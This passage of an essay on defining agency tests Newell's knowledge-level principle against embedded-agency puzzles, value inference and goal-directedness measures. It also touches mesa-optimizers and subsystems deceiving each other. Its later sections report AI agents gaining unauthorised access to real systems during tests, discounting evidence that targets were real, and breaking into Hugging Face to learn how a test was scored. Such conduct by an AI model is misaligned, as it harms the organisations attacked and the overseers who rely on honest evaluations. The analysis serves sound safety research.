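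Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping areas: decision theory, world models, delegation and subsystems. Each area is a problem for a different simplification that Newell made.

### Decision theory and the ten-dollar bill

Newell's agent has a set of actions and knows where each will lead. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how this can fail when an agent knows its own program. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It first searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. An agent that searches for long enough always takes the five, even though this procedure looks sensible.

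Let P be the sentence

(agent takes 5 → agent gets 5) and (agent takes 10 → agent gets 0).

The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it, and will therefore take the five.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the five and gets $5. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
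3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own program.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(□P → P) → □P. So the agent proves P and takes the five.

The agent has made no logical mistake. It rejects the ten because it can prove that taking it would yield nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the ten. More computing time doesn't help, since the fault appears only when the agent has enough time to find the proof.

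Newell's principle refers to actions that "will lead to" a goal, but he doesn't define the phrase. Suppose it means only the "if … then" of logic. An agent that knows its own program and everything that follows from it also knows which action it will take. Every action it won't take then leads to every goal, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If the office robot can prove that it will use the corridor, it also knows that if it waits at its dock the parcel will arrive by noon, so waiting enters the selected set. To avoid this, we have to read "lead to" as what *would* happen if the agent took the action, even when the agent is certain that it won't. Demski and Garrabrant regard a good account of such counterfactuals as an open problem. Expected utility doesn't provide one, because calculating the value of an action with probability zero means dividing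 zero by zero.

Making an agent uncertain about its own actions can fail as a remedy because it can produce absurd expectations. Suppose an agent almost always goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, so it keeps going left. Designers can instead force the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It then learns what happens when it acts unpredictably, but the same action may have different results as a settled habit. For example, a security guard might get away with a single random theft, but nobody would hire a guard they expected to steal.

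Newell did consider a program that reasons about itself. In an example of McCarthy's, a program learns that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike and that Pat knows Mike's number. It should conclude that it doesn't know whether Pat knows Mary's number. Newell accepted that the program needs a model of itself to report its ignorance, but thought that finding out what it knows is no different from finding out what Pat knows. That is plausible for telephone numbers, but in the five-and-ten problem the agent's conclusion about itself changes what it does, while a conclusion about Pat would not.

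People choose the ten-dollar bill without difficulty, and Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody can yet say exactly how. They don't predict that real machines will fail to choose it. The example is still a serious problem for a definition of rational agency, because the agent in it knows everything relevant and has plenty of time.

### World models and the size of knowledge

The second area concerns Newell's assumption that a body of knowledge has no size limit. Emmy can't store an accurate model of her world in full detail, partly because the model would have to include her and therefore itself. Standard Bayesian learning starts with a collection of possible worlds and eliminates those that conflict with the evidence. It loses many of its guarantees if the true world isn't in the collection. Logical induction is an early attempt at a substitute.

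Newell can treat most of this as approximation, since an agent with a small memory falls short of the ideal. Another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples is harder to treat that way. A mapmaker has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at her map and then build a different route. No amount of memory would make an accurate map possible. Newell allows knowledge to be false, so an observer could ascribe to the mapmaker a mistaken belief about the route. But if she also knows the builders' plan, her knowledge implies that her map is wrong, and under logical closure she knows that too.

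Goals also depend on world models, because an agent can express its goals only in the concepts it has. Demski and Garrabrant describe an "ontological crisis", in which an agent adopts a better model of the world that doesn't contain the things it valued. A robot would face a mild version if it had a parcel for the accounts department and learned that the company had split the department among three teams. An observer can use the principle to predict what the robot will do once it has a new goal, but not to determine which goal should replace the old one.

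### Delegation and trust

The third area is what Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation. An agent may want to improve itself or build a more capable successor while making sure that the result still pursues the agent's goals. Newell's agent gains knowledge but never redesigns itself, and its goals are fairly stable.

Newell's principle suits part of this problem well. To delegate, an agent has to trust a successor whose exact actions it cannot predict. A driver planning a route to an unfamiliar city does this when she leaves the steering to her future self. Newell's example of the man who knows about cars involves the same kind of trust, since the speaker predicts the result but not which tools the man will use.

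The difficulty comes from logical closure, under which knowing that a successor is rational amounts to knowing what it will do, which leaves nothing to take on trust. Formal models that drop this assumption have to avoid two problems. If an agent trusts its successor because it trusts its own reasoning, Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. If it trusts its successor for no reason, it may put a task off forever, because it is always confident of doing it later. The results Demski and Garrabrant report cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome. These are closer to Newell's agent, which has no notion of a best action, than to a maximiser.

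Aiming for an acceptable result also helps when the goal is slightly wrong. A coach who picks basketball players purely by height will get a less able team than one would expect from the general link between height and ability, and choosing more extreme cases makes such errors worse. Quantilization, a proposed remedy, picks at random from the best fraction f of a set of actions that people already trust. If the value estimates across this set are off by c on average, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c at 0.1 points, the expected overestimate is up to 1 point when choosing from the top tenth and up to 10 points when choosing from the top hundredth. Newell's rule that all acceptable actions are equal doesn't give this protection by itself, because it doesn't limit the choice to a trusted set.

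Delegation also raises the question of where goals come from. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of AI agents took on the goal of hacking the site, which they got from another AI agent, not from a human. An observer who knew that an agent had this goal could have used Newell's principle to predict its next steps, but the principle doesn't help predict that the agent would adopt the goal.

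### Agents inside agents

The fourth area concerns Newell's claim that an agent has no internal structure at the knowledge level, and that complex agents cannot be built out of simpler ones. Demski and Garrabrant describe a house-building agent that sets up a subsystem to build stairs. If the subsystem cares only about stairs, and not about how they fit into the house, it and the agent may work against each other. Parts of a single mind can conflict in the same way. If one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing, the second can score better by deceiving the first. An observer who ascribes one set of goals to the whole agent would miss the conflict.

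Newell allowed engineers to describe a component as if it were an agent. They could say, for example, that a memory "has" some knowledge, or that a message carries knowledge from one module to another. He knew that this can amount to explaining a mind by putting a smaller mind inside it. He answered that each component has limited goals and a limited environment, and that the system's designer controls both.

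That answer is good for Soar or the office robot, whose modules people wrote, but much weaker for a trained system. Training searches many possible programs for one that performs well, and the program it finds may itself be searching for ways to reach some objective. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Its objective has to be useful for the training task but need not be the same. For example, a process that selects programs for making pizza could produce one whose objective is to knead dough. Since no designer specified the inner system's goals, we can't rely on a designer having kept them narrow.

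### Behavioural and cognitive definitions

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, concludes that a definition of agency has to take cognition into account. He calls expected utility theory and Dennett's intentional stance "behavioural" definitions because they treat a system as a box that turns inputs into outputs. He makes the common objection that some utility function fits practically any behaviour, and also objects that a system with limited rationality can be trying to achieve a goal without taking the best actions for it. He argues that people have to examine how such a system thinks to find out what it is trying to achieve.

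Suppose a beginner at chess leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. An observer who assumes that she chooses well will conclude that she wanted to lose the queen, while one who assumes that she wants to win will conclude that she missed the threat. The move fits both explanations. Newell's ideal observer has particular trouble here, because under logical closure the beginner counts as knowing about the threat. But if she gasps and asks to take the move back, the observer learns something about her goal from her behaviour alone. Ngo shows that an observer needs some theory of the agent's mistakes, and further behaviour can sometimes supply one.

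Evan Hubinger and colleagues offer a cognitive definition. They count a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Ngo thinks this a promising start, but doubts that anyone could say what is explicitly represented in a human brain. He prefers a list of six abilities, each a matter of degree:

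- understanding that it is part of the world and affects it;
- considering many possible plans, including long ones;
- choosing plans by the value of their outcomes;
- caring about effects that are large or far in the future;
- being internally unified behind the plan it judges best;
- adapting the plan when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these, while a satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic has a little of the third. Ngo presents the list as a starting point, not a complete definition. An evaluator could assess some of the abilities, such as adapting plans, by watching the system, so his cognitive definition still draws partly on behaviour.

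In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a table of moves. They play identically, but only the first seems to be trying to win. Shah then reverses the rules, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone.

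Shah thinks the programs differ mainly in how they generalise. He calls a system goal-directed if people can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. He doesn't require an internal search, because many people pursue goals without having a goal built into their brains that they use to choose actions. A search isn't sufficient either, since a program could search for actions whose names begin with A. His definition is close to the strongest version of Newell's realism, which also relies on predictions in new situations.

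An observer could still defend the principle by saying that the table player wants to win and doesn't know the rules have changed. But the table has an entry for every position and no place to record the rules, so telling the program about them could not affect its moves.

### Whether there is one theory to find

People in agent foundations often say that "we are confused about agency", usually as a reason to delay advanced AI until the mathematics is better developed. In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth, who works in the field, replies that this is overstated and, at about 65% confidence, wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory all study agency and share many concepts. He compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, and many different mechanisms. He would rather researchers named the specific things they don't understand,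 such as how one system can reliably let another correct it.

A commenter objects that expected utility theory has anomalies that point to a better theory, much as anomalies in physics led to Einstein's. Wyeth answers that expected utility works well for ideal agents, and that he sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory for limited ones. Another critic argues that a biologist before Darwin could have defended the biology of his day the same way. This is a fair warning, because people find it hard to notice when they lack a concept.

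If Wyeth is right, Newell's principle could be true of agents in general and still be a poor definition of them, as "living things evolve" would be for life. Either way, the field has not settled on a replacement. *Math for AI safety*, from September 2026, still calls for precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that people could use to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs. It describes one starting point, a model of the world combined with a utility function, which is recognisably a numerical version of Newell's knowledge and goals.

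### Newell's answer, and what structure costs

Newell's best reply to all these critics is that structure belongs to the level below. He never proposed to describe intelligent systems only at the knowledge level. He also expected that an observer could often predict an agent without knowing its structure. His reason, which he took from Herbert Simon, was that when an organism adapts well to its task, its behaviour depends on the task and reveals little about its structure. For example, a competent robot's route reflects the layout of the building, and an observer learns about its software mainly when the robot makes mistakes.

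This reply works fairly well for subsystems and limited memory, which engineers can study at the symbol level while keeping the principle as an ideal. It doesn't work for the five-and-ten problem. Newell attributes failures of the principle to limits on processing, but the agent in that problem fails because it has enough processing to find the proof. The fault is in the idea of an action "leading to" a goal, which is part of the knowledge level itself.

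Defining agents by their structure also has drawbacks, chiefly that it may exclude agents built differently. Russell and Subramanian put no conditions on an agent's internal workings because they wanted planning and reasoning to count only as means of finding the right action. They also wanted to leave room for researchers such as Rodney Brooks, who held that a system could do the right thing without either. A definition that required explicit search would also make Soar less of an agent each time it learned, because its chunking replaces searches with stored rules.

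Even a modest structural condition can be hard to apply. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that having a goal means making an arbitrary choice about what to value, so a goal-directed system needs a persistent state that keeps track of the choice. If a language-model agent rereads its instructions from a text file before every step, its goal persists in the file and not in the model's weights. Such an agent meets the condition only if the file counts as part of the agent.

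A looser condition would require only that some part of the system, whatever it is made of, holds the goal and helps select the action. This would admit a neural network, a rule-based program and probably the agent with its text file. It would exclude Shah's lookup table, because an engineer who wanted the table to play for a different result would have to rewrite the moves one by one. But people could apply this condition only to systems they can inspect or alter, and outsiders often can't do either with a company's AI model.

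## Whether any behaviour could break the principle

Outsiders who can't inspect an AI model can judge it only by its behaviour, and behaviour can hardly count against Newell's principle, because he defines knowledge as whatever makes the principle work. Suppose an observer decides that the office robot wants to deliver a parcel and knows that the corridor leads to the right office, but the robot stays at its dock. With that goal and that knowledge, it would have gone down the corridor, so by definition the observer is wrong about the goal, the knowledge or both. An agent can therefore never have a goal, know how to achieve it and fail to act. This objection may show that the principle is empty, though not that it is false. If the principle is empty, it fails the first of the five tests.

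### Four explanations of one turn

A single action is enough to show the problem. The robot reaches a junction with a parcel on board and turns down the corridor. At least four pairs of goal and belief lead to that turn:

| Goal | Belief |
|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel by noon | The corridor leads to the office in time |
| Recharge | The charging dock is at the far end of the corridor |
| Get upstairs with dry wheels | The lift lobby and the ramp are wet |
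| Deliver the parcel late | Only the corridor is slow enough to miss noon |

Knowledge in Newell's sense can be false, so an observer can't dismiss the second pair just because the dock is somewhere else. The goal in the fourth pair is the opposite of the goal in the first. Anyone can produce more pairs by choosing a goal at random and adding the belief that only the corridor leads to it.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

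Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that simplicity can't be relied on to choose among these pairs, though most people would choose the first because it seems the simplest. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what an agent values from its actions. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores every action in every state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, a complete rule for what to do. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π.

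They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer can't help. Every reward function still fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π anyway. They then measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three useless pairs turn out to be very simple:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
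- a planner that takes whichever action scores highest at that moment, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whichever action scores lowest, with the negative of that reward.

Any pair that fits generates π in one short step, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each of the three useless pairs needs only a few more instructions than π, so all three are almost as simple as a fitting pair can be.

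The reversal in the third pair works for any agent. If the negative of a planner is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the negative pair fits whenever the original does. A robot that values delivery and plans well makes the same turn in every building as a robot that values failure and always does what is worst by its own values. Their descriptions differ only by two minus signs, so they are almost equally simple, and a program that learned someone's values by looking for the simplest explanation might try to achieve the opposite of what that person wants.

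The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen pair is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the useless ones. It would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. But the minus-sign problem doesn't depend on that argument. They conclude that people interpret one another by sharing assumptions about what is reasonable, and that people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

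Newell might reply that he allows only one planner, the principle of rationality, which excludes the robot that always does what is worst by its own values. But Newell's observer can still explain that robot's behaviour by ascribing false beliefs to it, as in the fourth row of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs as part of the planner, so an observer who must use Newell's principle but is free to ascribe any beliefs has much the same choice of explanations.

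### A utility function for everything

The second useless pair is a version of the familiar argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For a system with policy π, let

U(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise,

where s is the situation and a the action. A robot that spins on the spot until its battery dies maximises this function perfectly, and a stone maximises one by lying still. To call a system a maximiser of expected utility therefore excludes nothing, unless there is some limit on which utility functions count.

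Newell's objection to preferences that dictate every choice applies here. He says in a footnote that using them "abandons the enterprise" of connecting actions to goals through knowledge of the task. The spinning robot's knowledge contributes nothing, because an observer who deleted the floor map from the description would make exactly the same predictions.

The objection applies to convenient beliefs as well as convenient preferences. An observer might say that the robot wants to recharge, then after every turn change where it supposedly believes the dock is to match where it went. This also fails to explain the robot's behaviour, because the "knowledge" only restates its movements.

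### Fixing the ascription in advance

Behaviour can break the principle under Newell's assumptions of a shared environment and fairly stable goals, because together they allow the goals and knowledge ascribed to an agent in one situation to fail to explain what it does in another.

Suppose the robot's next parcel is for the reception desk, in the opposite direction from the corridor. The floors have dried, and the robot's camera has passed over them. An observer who keeps all four goals, and changes the beliefs only where the robot has seen something new, now gets a different prediction from each goal. A robot that wants to deliver on time goes to reception. One that wants to recharge goes down the corridor again, one that wants to get upstairs takes any route up, and one that wants to be late goes anywhere but reception. If the robot drives straight to the desk, only the first pair of goal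 and beliefs fits its behaviour.

If a robot's action doesn't fit the goals and knowledge an observer has ascribed to it, the observer could still keep the ascription by saying that the robot's goal changed overnight or that it misread a label. So an action never contradicts the principle alone, only the principle combined with a particular ascription. Other sciences have the same difficulty. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and attributed the deviation to an unseen planet. That was reasonable because they could look for the planet, and they found Neptune in 1846. Similarly, saying that the robot misread the label is reasonable if someone can check whether the label was smudged.

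Behaviour can therefore contradict a claim about a particular system. An observer fixes a description of the system's goals and knowledge in advance, then claims that it predicts the system's choices over a stated range of situations better than a description without goals does. Several groups of researchers have defined such comparisons precisely.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent from a record of its inputs and outputs. In their terms, a device follows a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses outputs that serve a goal, with occasional errors. Let M_d be the probability of the recorded outputs, averaged over all the devices the observer considers possible, and M_g the same for agents. If the observer starts with even odds, then

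P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

One test of this method for telling agents from devices used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, while an agent had one of the balloons as its goal. When the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the method classified it as a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. On another path, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. It still counted as an agent, because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

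The method also penalises explanations that rely on a change of goal. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With a single fixed goal, the device explanation was more probable. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), the agent explanation became much more probable than the device explanation. Each change of goal lowers the probability of the agent explanation, so an explanation that needs a new goal at every step will be less probable than one that describes the behaviour with a simple rule.

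The answer depends on what the observer puts on the two lists. The list of goals contained only balloons, so it left out avoiding walls, a goal someone might attribute to the wall-following triangle. The method also has no third category, so it gave a randomly moving triangle a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither explanation fitted it well. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge.

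### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that a record of what a system did can't distinguish purpose from luck. A rock might be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three, on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

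0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, 0.30. Now suppose that an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the ice should switch to left. A clockwork mouse that always goes right will carry on. Before the change, the two mice behaved identically.

Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that makes such changes throughout a system to work out which parts are decisions and which are goals. They prove the procedure correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent maximises expected utility after every change. It therefore can't identify an irrational agent as an agent. If a mouse wanted the cheese, understood the ice and still went right, the experimenter would classify it as a non-agent, like the clockwork.

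The phrase "knows about the ice" could bring back the circularity, since an observer can explain any failure to switch by saying that the mouse hadn't noticed. Kenton and colleagues suggest giving the mouse repeated trials on the new ice until its behaviour settles. The experimenter can then ascribe knowledge to the mouse because it has had every opportunity to learn, without relying on the choice in question. This improves on Newell's definition, though it still assumes that the mouse can learn.

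By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on as the room got colder. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. The same goes for most policies that a program learns by trial and error and that no longer change after training. Orseau and colleagues take a different view of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can play well without searching ahead, and they think its behaviour strongly invites describing it as wanting to win. A language-model agent is an intermediate case. Its weights usually stay fixed while it works, but it can read a notice that the corridor is locked and take the lift instead.

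### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a single decision between n options, the observer considers predictions of the form

π_β(d) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d).

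When β is 0, this prediction is a random guess, and as β grows, it concentrates on the best option. The score is the average log probability that the best-fitting prediction gives to the system's actual choices, minus ln(1/n), the log probability of a random guess among n options. It is called maximum entropy goal-directedness because each prediction is as random as possible for a given level of success.

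For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign would mark such cases. But as in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the sign wouldn't show whether the mouse dislikes cheese or wrongly believes that the cheese is on the other side.

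MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids a utility function that fits any behaviour by letting the evaluator choose which outcomes the utility depends on, and leave out the system's own actions. If the utility could depend on those actions, every system that always does the same thing in the same situation would get the maximum score. For this reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would reveal little. An evaluator would do better to measure the model's effect on something else, such as whether a program passes its tests.

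They also found that success counts for less when the task is easy. They enlarged the goal from one square to four in a grid with a cliff along one edge, and scored the best policy each time. Its score for reaching the goal fell because more policies would have succeeded without aiming at it. A low score doesn't prove that a system lacks goals, because the evaluator may have measured the wrong outcome. The score also applies only to the situations in which the evaluator measured it, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places.

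### How far behaviour can predict

An observer who has correctly identified a system as an agent may still be unable to predict what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines a case that is very favourable to the observer, who knows the agent's utility function and has unlimited data from one environment. The agent always maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world, and it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in that environment.

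Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. In this group, B helps everyone and A helps half. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients taking a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. It seems obvious that the AI will prefer B, but the data don't show how the other 60% would respond to each treatment with their blood pressure changed. The AI has to have some belief about this, and the observer can't tell what it is. If Δ is the advantage the AI expects from B over A across all patients, then the known group contributes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the others could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. So

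−0.4 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.8.

Since Δ could be positive or negative, the AI might choose either treatment. If 90% of patients already had that blood pressure and the success rates were the same, the known group would contribute 0.45 to Δ and the others between −0.1 and 0.1. Δ would then be at least 0.35, so the observer could rule out A.

Earlier behaviour can therefore rule out some future choices if the new situation is close enough to the old one. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI learns only that the patients have changed in some way, and not how, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any choice. The limits on its future choices are looser if its model is slightly wrong or it pursues only an approximation of the intended goal, and tighter if the observer has seen it in several environments.

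If the AI chooses A for the new patients, that doesn't show it has breached the principle, because an unobserved belief could justify the choice. An observer can identify a breach only if the agent's earlier behaviour, or other evidence about its beliefs, has already ruled out any belief that would justify the action. Bellot and colleagues show that some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour at all. For example, an observer can never tell from an AI's decisions whether it believes a person would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to a different group.

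### Choosing a frame

All these tests require the observer to choose something first, such as a list of goals or a set of outcomes to measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They say agency requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate inside the system, a goal, and behaviour that adapts in pursuit of that goal. In their view, an observer can't establish any of these without a prior choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame.

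Whether a stick counts as part of the person holding it can depend on what they are doing with it. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A rule that gives a different output for each input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. In each case, people need a further standard to decide which answer is meaningful.

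Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to future work. They often call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their examples require. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, but once a physicist has chosen one, a measurement of the speed can be wrong. Frames for agency also differ in usefulness. Attributing a goal to the rock helps predict nothing that its weight doesn't, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as one way to choose a frame. Their argument does rule out calling a system an agent without saying where its boundary lies and which goals and situations the claim covers. An observer who makes these choices after seeing the behaviour can always make the claim fit it.

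### Whether language-model agents have stable goals

An ascription fixed in advance is useful only if the agent's goals last long enough to test. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that the goals of language-model agents last that long. They give four reasons, all about the language model inside the agent. The model keeps no record between calls, can answer the same prompt differently each time, can change its output a lot when the wording changes slightly, and receives everything as text.

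Two of these are less damaging than they sound. The agent has a lasting state if the observer counts its stored instructions and history as part of it, as with the agent that rereads its instructions from a text file. Perrier and Bennett reply that continuity then depends on how someone selects and summarises the history. That is a good reason to test the whole arrangement, but not to deny that it has goals. Some randomness doesn't matter much either, because Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues both allow for agents that make mistakes.

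Sensitivity to wording is more serious. Suppose one person asks an agent to buy the cheapest train ticket, and another asks it for the ticket that costs least. If it buys different tickets for the same journey, an observer would have to ascribe a different goal for each phrasing, and neither goal would help predict what the agent does with a third. Perrier and Bennett argue for measuring this sort of stability before, during and after deployment. They base their argument on the design of these systems and on earlier findings about language models, so it doesn't show how stable any particular agent is.

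Language-model agents usually get their goals from instructions, so the observer shouldn't expect one goal to last across all tasks. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the utility function's variables. The stable goal is then to follow whatever instruction the agent is given, and the observer can test for it by changing the instruction. Even this goal may not hold, as in the attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents adopted a goal from another agent.

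A language-model agent's dependence on text also weakens Newell's assumption of a shared environment. A receptionist and a robot can both see a wet floor, but a language-model agent may have only a description of its surroundings, and that description may be false.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 false descriptions of this kind contributed to several real break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released versions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company disclosed a fourth case in September, which it had missed in its first search of 141,000 transcripts, and found no more when it searched 481 million. Anthropic explained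 in its September assessment that the instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

The models may not have known that their targets were real, or they may have known and carried on. Newell's principle is compatible with either explanation, depending on the goals we pair with it.

| What the model knew | What it wanted | Carrying on |
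|---|---|---|
| It believed the target was simulated | To leave real systems alone and, if that allowed it, finish the exercise | Follows the principle, from a false belief |
| It knew the target was real | To finish the exercise | Follows the principle |
| It knew the target was real | To leave real systems alone and, if that allowed it, finish the exercise | Breaks the principle |

An observer who relies on Newell's definition will never report the third case. Since the model carried on, the observer will conclude that it lacked either the knowledge or the goal that would have stopped it, and will move the case into one of the other rows. But the difference between the first two rows matters a great deal for preventing another break-in. Giving the first model accurate information about the target should be enough to stop it, while the second model needs different goals.

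Anthropic's own explanation doesn't fit neatly into any row. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company blamed failures of operational security and two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Its September assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Willingness to do harm belongs in the second row. Motivated reasoning is harder to place because Newell treats knowledge and goals as separate, but here the goal seems to have affected what the model believed. If an agent accepts evidence only when it suits the task, an observer can't infer what the agent knows from the evidence available to it. Under logical closure, a model knew that the target was real if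 its evidence implied this, even if the model concluded otherwise.

To separate the explanations, testers need evidence other than the break-in itself. The most direct experiment, following Kenton and colleagues, would be to repeat the exercise in a sealed copy and change only what the model learns about the target. In some runs the testers would say plainly that the target belongs to a real organisation that hasn't agreed to the test, and in others they would leave clues of different strengths. A model that stops once it has clear information fits the first row, and one that carries on anyway fits the second. The experiment isn't conclusive, since a model may suspect that the warning is part of another simulation.

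A second experiment would test for motivated reasoning. The testers could give a fresh copy of the model the clues from the original transcript, with no task to finish, and ask whether the clues describe a real system. If the copy usually answers yes, but the model doing the exercise treated the same clues as part of the simulation, the difference comes from having the task. If both classify the system as simulated, the model is probably just bad at recognising real systems.

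According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a mistaken connection can't explain this case. But a model can have internet access without realising that a particular target is real or off limits, so the incident alone doesn't show that Mythos 5 knew.

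Goals can be as hard to identify as beliefs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, and an obvious explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Either goal could lead to the same break-in, but afterwards an agent that wants the answers will look for them and use them, while one that wants to understand the scoring will look for the grading rules.

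Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's own incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they happened. Newell's definition doesn't supply an ascription of goals that is independent of the break-ins, but those other transcripts could. Suppose they showed that a model consistently gave up tasks when it learned that finishing them would harm a real system. Suppose also that, during the break-in, the model wrote that its target was real before carrying on. An observer could then infer the model's goals from the earlier tasks and its knowledge from what it wrote, and would have good evidence that it had breached the principle.

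## Whether language-model agents act on what they know

Language-model agents sometimes write down the right action and then take a different one. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, in which a system fails to act on knowledge that it states or that a test shows it has. Experiments on this gap measure what a model knows separately from the action it takes, so they avoid most of the circularity in Newell's definition, and their results can count against his principle.

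A gap between what an agent knows and what it does doesn't always mean that the agent has broken the principle. Suppose the office robot reports that the lift lobby is wet, then drives through it. It may have broken the principle by ignoring a corridor that it knew would get it to its destination dry and on time. It may instead not have known what to do, because it hadn't worked out which route avoided the wet floor. Or it may have cared more about arriving early than about staying dry, and so acted on a competing goal. An experimenter needs further evidence to tell which explanation is right. The experimenter also has to count only the knowledge that the robot could use in time, since under logical closure failing to work out the dry route would be a breach too.

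### Knowing which button to press

In a bandit task, an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. It has to balance trying new options against repeating the best one so far. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave this task to Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model. The options were coloured buttons, and the model had 50 presses to earn as much reward as it could.

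The researchers also told the model to write out a standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB), do the calculations and act on the result. UCB scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent presses the button more often. In a simple version that the researchers used for training data, a button with average reward r after n presses gets

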